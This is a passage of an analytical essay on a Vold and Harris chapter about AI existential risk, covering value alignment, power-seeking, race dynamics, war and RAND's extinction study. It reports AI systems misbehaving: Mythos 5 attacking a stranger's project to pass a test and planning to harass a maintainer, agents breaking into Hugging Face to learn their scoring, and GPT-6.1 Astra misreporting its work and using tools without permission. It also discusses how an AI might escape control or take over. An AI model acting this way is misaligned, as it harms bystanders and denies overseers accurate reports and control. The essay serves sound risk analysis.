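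The step to C2 has another weakness, which the exchange does not address. Vold and Harris say that C2 follows "by conjunction" from C1 and P3, but two things can each be possible without being possible together. C1 is also about what people could build, while P3 is only about what is logically possible. If every training method able to produce a powerful system also happened to give it decent values, P3 would still be true, because the link would not be logical, but nobody could build the system that C2 describes. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that people could end up with a powerful system that has bad goals.

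### The value alignment problem

That reason is the difficulty of giving a system the right goals. Vold and Harris divide the problem into three parts, starting with identifying human values. People are often confused about what they value, and cultures seem to differ, although some psychologists think that they share a basic set. If everything people care about came down to a single value, such as happiness, designers would only have to find it. But if there are many irreducible values, designers need the complete list, and some conflicts between values may have no right answer. Russell considers leaving a value out one of the most common failures, as in the ocean example, where nobody thought to mention the air.

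People who know what they want may still state it badly. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but he didn't want that to include his food. Russell and Peter Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose score depends on how much dirt it picks up. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up. Vold and Harris are unsure whether such examples reveal much about more advanced systems.

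In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks they reveal little, because language models understand instructions far better than simple reward-seeking programs do. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that designers no longer have to write every human value into a formula. But Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when researchers asked it directly, and it attacked anyway, so a model's answers are a poor guide to what it will do many steps into a difficult task.

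The third part of the problem would remain even if the engineering worked perfectly. People are not reliably kind to one another or to other species, so a machine that faithfully adopted their values could amplify their faults. It might also fix today's values in place and prevent moral progress. Vold and Harris are right to worry about this, but it doesn't support C2, because a system with all our moral failings would fit human values.

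Vold and Harris introduce alignment as a way to "avoid C2" and later describe it as a way to avoid P4. But C2 is only the claim that people could build an uncontrollable system with bad goals. Aligning the systems that people do build would make a catastrophe less likely without refuting C2. Refuting it would require showing that nobody could build such a system, not even a careless developer in a hurry.

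### From useful subgoals to dangerous ones

Omohundro supports instrumental convergence by pointing out that all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these would help a system achieve almost any goal. Bostrom concludes that a very wide range of final goals would lead a system to seek unlimited resources. In his best-known example, a superintelligent paperclip maker takes over much of the Earth's natural resources, including those that people need to live.

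In P4, Vold and Harris go further and say that the shared subgoals are harmful to human interests. But acquiring resources, as a company does when it buys electricity, is not harmful in itself. It becomes a threat to humanity only when it goes far enough.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve most goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The argument for existential risk requires a third, stronger still, that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still refuse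 to obtain it at humanity's expense.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in 2021. They defined an agent's power in a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_{R\sim c}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a possible set of rewards, $c$ describes how probable each set is, and $V_R^*$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards. The weight the agent gives to later rewards is $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to collect future rewards, taken over the possible sets of rewards.

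Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a room where it can settle in one of two places. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. With more places in the room, shutdown is best in a smaller share of the assignments.

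Thorstad doubts that such counts can predict behaviour. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but having many criminal options doesn't make a crime likely. An agent's behaviour depends on the values it has learned, and the theorem does not model learning.

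This is a serious objection to P4 as Vold and Harris word it, but the incidents of 2026 count against the more comforting part of the bank analogy. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project to pass a test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how somebody was scoring them. In terms of the analogy, both are closer to robbing the bank than to earning a salary. But neither was close to an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's strongest claim still lacks support.

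The distinction also weakens Vold and Harris's argument about self-improvement. They argue that better reasoning is so widely useful that a system "would be driven" to improve itself. They again infer what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. A system might value something else more, or find a modest improvement sufficient. The objection matters less where a developer sets a system to work on its own successor.

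C3 still holds without P4, since it is only the claim that people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. A system with a lethal goal, like Russell's ocean machine, would be enough. But without P4, the argument gives no reason to expect danger from the many goals that look harmless, so Vold and Harris have less reason to think the threat extends beyond a few badly chosen goals.

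### Very unlikely, and only indirect?

The argument does not support Vold and Harris's verdict that the risk is very improbable, since C3 would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion or one in two. Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, is better suited to estimating that chance. Its steps are that powerful AI is feasible, that there are incentives to build it, that it is difficult to align, that it will seek power, that it will disempower humanity, and that this will be a catastrophe. Readers can assign each step a probability, conditional on the earlier steps, and multiply them. The probabilities are still guesses, but readers can see which ones make the result high or low. Häggström, who defends much the same argument as Vold and Harris, puts the risk over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

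The estimate seems to be low partly because the published scenarios are hard to take seriously. Vold and Harris borrow the word "bemusing" for them and suggest treating them as toy examples. That is fair, but an implausible illustration is not evidence that the general danger is small, because any detailed story about a future accident is improbable and there may be a great many of them.

Vold and Harris also conclude that the argument supports only an indirect risk, because no AI in the scenarios directly eliminates the whole population. The risk is indirect in the solar panel and paperclip scenarios, where people die because they have lost their habitat or resources, but not in the ocean machine scenario. Russell has the machine's reaction use up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, which is too little to kill everyone, since people at sea level would still breathe about as much oxygen as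 people in Bogotá do today. But if the reaction used up most of the oxygen, it would kill people almost everywhere. Air without enough oxygen would reach people in the same way as the atmospheric toxin in the chapter's own example of a direct risk. The AI is also close to the deaths in the causal chain, since it designs the reaction and sets it off.

The other direct case, from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is an AI that kills everyone to prevent interference. Vold and Harris think such an AI would need something like consciousness, so they discuss it under weaponization, apart from the control problem. They add that many experts see serious obstacles to building consciousness into a machine.

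Vold and Harris's account of motivation doesn't require a system to be conscious. In a footnote, they explain that by a system's motivations they mean its subgoals, the strategies it will use to achieve its final goals. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may attribute beliefs and aims to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In this sense, a system that isn't conscious can aim to keep running, and could adopt the further subgoal of removing people who might switch it off. Mythos 5 planned how to wear down a maintainer with fake accounts, and we can describe or predict that behaviour without deciding whether the system is conscious.

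Doubts about machine consciousness are therefore no reason to think this scenario unlikely. It is more relevant to ask, as Thorstad does, whether a system would value freedom from interference enough to kill everyone to secure it. The scenario is also an example of the control problem, because no person in it intends harm and the system acts against its makers' wishes.

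## How could an AI race, war or deliberate misuse lead to existential catastrophe?

The chapter's other two routes to existential catastrophe start with people, who may compete to build AI too fast or use it to do deliberate harm. The AI can lead to deaths indirectly, through a chain of several events.

### Racing and safety

Vold and Harris take two cases from Bostrom. In the first, engineers can't design or install the necessary controls until the system is nearly finished, because the controls have to fit its components. A careful team would then have to pause, and in a close race it would lose its lead to a team that carried on. In the second, the controls make the system slower or less capable, so a safe system loses to an unsafe one.

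A team with a large lead, say a year, can spend three months on controls or accept a slower system and still finish first.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each rival, where $e$ stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At $e=0$ teams do not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

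Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

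or $s=1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and full enmity, each team chooses $s=1/2$, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A higher $\mu$ also helps, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also know each other's. When everything is public, the team with the highest capability wins, but it must give up enough safety to deter the runner-up from overtaking it. If its lead is $\Delta$, it chooses a safety level of $s=\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, since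 nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, which brings them closer to the public case.

The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that no regulator or customer intervenes. It also assumes that a team taking every precaution never has a disaster, so it measures only the danger that competition adds. If nobody yet knows how to align a powerful system, even a careful team could cause a disaster.

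Vold and Harris think that cutting corners on safety would mostly cause ordinary failures, such as badly stated objectives or weaknesses that attackers exploit. It would pose an existential risk only if the neglected precaution would have kept people in control of a very powerful system, for instance by giving it a motive not to improve itself. In that case, competition explains why nobody took the precaution, but the catastrophe is the one described in the control problem argument.

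### A shelved model and a lead over China

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in a Wall Street Journal story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

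A company in a tight race would not be expected to hold back a release, and Zeff calls OpenAI's decision a rare case. But it is only weak evidence against the race model. OpenAI went on to develop future models that it expected to be even more capable, whereas Bostrom's first case requires a halt in development. The commercial cost was probably modest too, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to withhold it. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model whose danger customers would never notice.

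Holding back a release also does not prevent accidents inside a company. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test.

That September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The race model explains why companies would ask for a slowdown but not slow down alone. A team that becomes more careful by itself mostly makes it easier for another team to win, while an agreement could leave every team better off. Armstrong and colleagues recommend such agreements, along with joint projects and other ways of building trust.

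American developers might seem to have a large enough lead over China to be more cautious. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips now and 141,000 in early 2028.

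Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, five times China's 15%. The US lead in models is harder to measure. The commentator Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, estimates it at nine months, up from three to six.

But safety in the race model depends on the lead over the second-best team, which is probably another American company. Epoch AI, the research group that Cottier and Bye write for, has found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held that record. The lead over China would therefore give American developers time for safety only if they slowed down together, through an agreement or a law. Even then, the formula $\Delta/e$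 implies that the same lead produces less safety the more each side fears the other's victory.

### How talk of a race could lead to war

A race could also be dangerous even if every AI system worked perfectly. Vold and Harris report an argument by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that merely describing AI development as a race for dominance could provoke a conflict. Military language encourages governments to see competitors as enemies. A government that believes a rival is about to gain lasting technological superiority has a reason to attack first, whether or not the belief is true. Fear of a rival's AI could therefore start a war in which no AI is used. Vold and Harris leave open whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe, and mention nuclear war as the most likely way it could become one.

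Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly argue that fear of the shift of economic and technological power towards Asia could strengthen the sense of an arms race, even if the shift itself is harmless. That would make cooperation harder and divert money from other existential risks.

This creates a problem for Bostrom's remedy, because a large lead gives the leading side more time to work on safety but also gives the trailing side more reason to fear permanent inferiority. Vold and Harris discuss these two effects in successive sections without connecting them. A country that wanted to use its lead for safety would also have to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use it against them.

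Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, are not very worried that AI will cause a major war. In 2025 they published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

### Hidden submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles help guarantee this, because an enemy cannot be sure of finding them all. Vold and Harris describe how AI might remove that guarantee, since better surveillance, underwater drones and data analysis could let a state track an adversary's submarines closely enough to destroy them. A state that feared losing its weapons this way would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI could therefore contribute to a nuclear war by changing what each side can do, or thinks it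 can do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whom the chapter cites for this scenario, wrote in 2019 that its plausibility remained to be seen. Neither they nor Vold and Harris offer technical evidence that AI could find the submarines. The task looks very hard, because an attacker would have to locate every submarine at sea at about the same time and destroy them all before any could fire. A single survivor could still devastate many cities. Better data analysis might well make it easier to follow some submarines some of the time, but that would be far from enough.

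A mistaken belief that a state can track submarines is much easier to produce than the ability itself. Vold and Harris cite Jean-Marc Rickli's point that deterrence is psychological and depends on how each side perceives the other's capabilities and intentions. A state might gamble on a first strike because it overrates its own tracking, or because it overrates its rival's and fears losing the chance to fire, even if the rival has no such system. These errors would be hard to correct because a state that could track submarines would keep it secret, and one that couldn't would have no way to prove it.

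Uncertainty can also make governments cautious, because a leader who is unsure whether the tracking works has a very good reason not to risk the country by relying on it. The scenario is most dangerous when leaders are already convinced that war is coming and think waiting would be worse.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in computer networks. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's systems before a crisis begins.

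### Malicious users and autonomous weapons

Under weaponization, Vold and Harris discuss deliberate attacks, malfunctioning weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention. People can already misuse AI for hacking, disinformation or drone attacks, but none of these comes close to threatening everyone. An existential attack might instead use AI to launch a country's whole nuclear arsenal or to invent a deadly airborne virus. Vold and Harris class these risks as indirect.

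Vold and Harris reach the same conclusion about autonomous weapons. The main worry is that such weapons make it easier to go to war, so more disputes turn into wars. Those wars would lead to extinction only through a long chain of events, including political disruption, perhaps failing states, and mass murder. As with submarines, the mere belief that a rival has the weapons could make a crisis worse.

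Vold and Harris think these dangers resemble those of nuclear weapons, but they don't discuss one difference. Killing on a huge scale with conventional weapons has always required many people willing to take part, and autonomous weapons could remove that requirement.

Competition may also push armies towards weapons they do not fully trust. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former American defence official Bob Work, who was aware of the risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their "machine speed" put it at a disadvantage. If a weapon adopted for that reason malfunctioned, the accident would have a structural cause.

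Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a scenario in which drones carrying explosives somehow learn to operate without their human controllers and destroy humanity. Vold and Harris object that "somehow" leaves the critical step unexplained. The scenario is a case of malicious use if hackers take over the drones, and of the control problem if the drones' software unexpectedly starts to improve itself and develops hostile goals.

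The drones could also malfunction in a simpler way, attacking the wrong people without becoming any more intelligent. They could kill a great many people, but they would soon run out of fuel and explosives. To threaten humanity, they would need control of the factories and supply lines that support them.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Some security specialists dismiss all such stories. In *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, calls them "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit. The stories may help with recruitment, but that has no bearing on whether the scenarios are physically possible.

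For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team asked whether an AI could kill everyone by using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilization with survivors did not count as extinction.

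The team concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Nuclear winter would most likely not kill everyone either. The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable by deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on a large scale, if it could hide this from international monitoring.

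According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps even unintentionally.

These findings make the two war scenarios less convincing as routes to extinction, because both would probably end in a nuclear exchange. They make misuse look more serious, because an engineered pandemic could kill almost everyone, though Vold and Harris class it as an indirect risk.

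Vermeer also writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That conclusion follows largely from the scope of the study, which covered only deliberate attempts. Russell's ocean machine, which uses up oxygen as a side effect, would fall outside it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control by similar means could then take as long as it needed to achieve any other goal, including human extinction. A commenter objected that this changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of causing extinction.

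The commenter is right about the calculations, and the reply leaves them mostly intact. But the reply makes an important point about Vermeer's four requirements. An AI that controls critical infrastructure, has people secretly working for it and no longer depends on society is already largely beyond human control. For an AI acting on its own, the decisive step would be escaping that control, which would happen before any of the killing that RAND analysed. Deliberate misuse depends less on that step, because a human attacker could supply the aim and some of the secrecy.

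### Causes and endings

The chapter's categories mostly describe how trouble starts. Sorting the same cases by where the existential harm arises produces a different grouping.

| Case | Vold and Harris's category | What AI contributes | Where the existential harm arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting corners on safety | Structural | A prize worth taking risks for | Loss of control over the winner's system |
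| War over technological dominance | Structural | Fear of a rival's AI | Mass destruction, probably nuclear |
| Exposed submarines | Structural | Tracking, or a false belief in it | Mass destruction by nuclear weapons |
| Engineered pandemic | Misuse | Help for an attacker | Mass destruction by disease |
| War with autonomous weapons | Misuse | Cheaper war that needs fewer soldiers | Mass destruction |
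| Malfunctioning weapons | Misuse | Faulty decisions | Mass destruction, or loss of control if nobody can stop them |

Malfunction is plainly in the wrong category, since a malfunctioning weapon causes an accident by Vold and Harris's definition. They partly acknowledge this when they write that their weaponization scenarios involve malicious intent "for the most part". They seem to have grouped the cases by the equipment involved, although the category is supposed to depend on intention.

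An AI race, war and deliberate misuse are better understood as causes of two outcomes, loss of control and mass destruction. Each outcome can also lead to the other. An AI beyond human control might kill people in vast numbers, and a government losing a war might give its AI systems powers that it could not take back.

Because these risks overlap, estimating the total by adding up separate probabilities for the control problem, the race and weaponization would count some catastrophes twice, such as one caused by a system that escapes control because its makers were in a hurry. Preventive measures also differ in how many of these risks they reduce. Better alignment would do little against a state or group that wants to kill, while less hostility between states would reduce both the pressure to cut corners and the danger of war.

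Broader definitions of existential catastrophe include outcomes other than extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. A government might use such systems to make itself impossible to remove. A permanent regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe on these definitions, even though people would still control the AI and most of the population might be alive and well fed.
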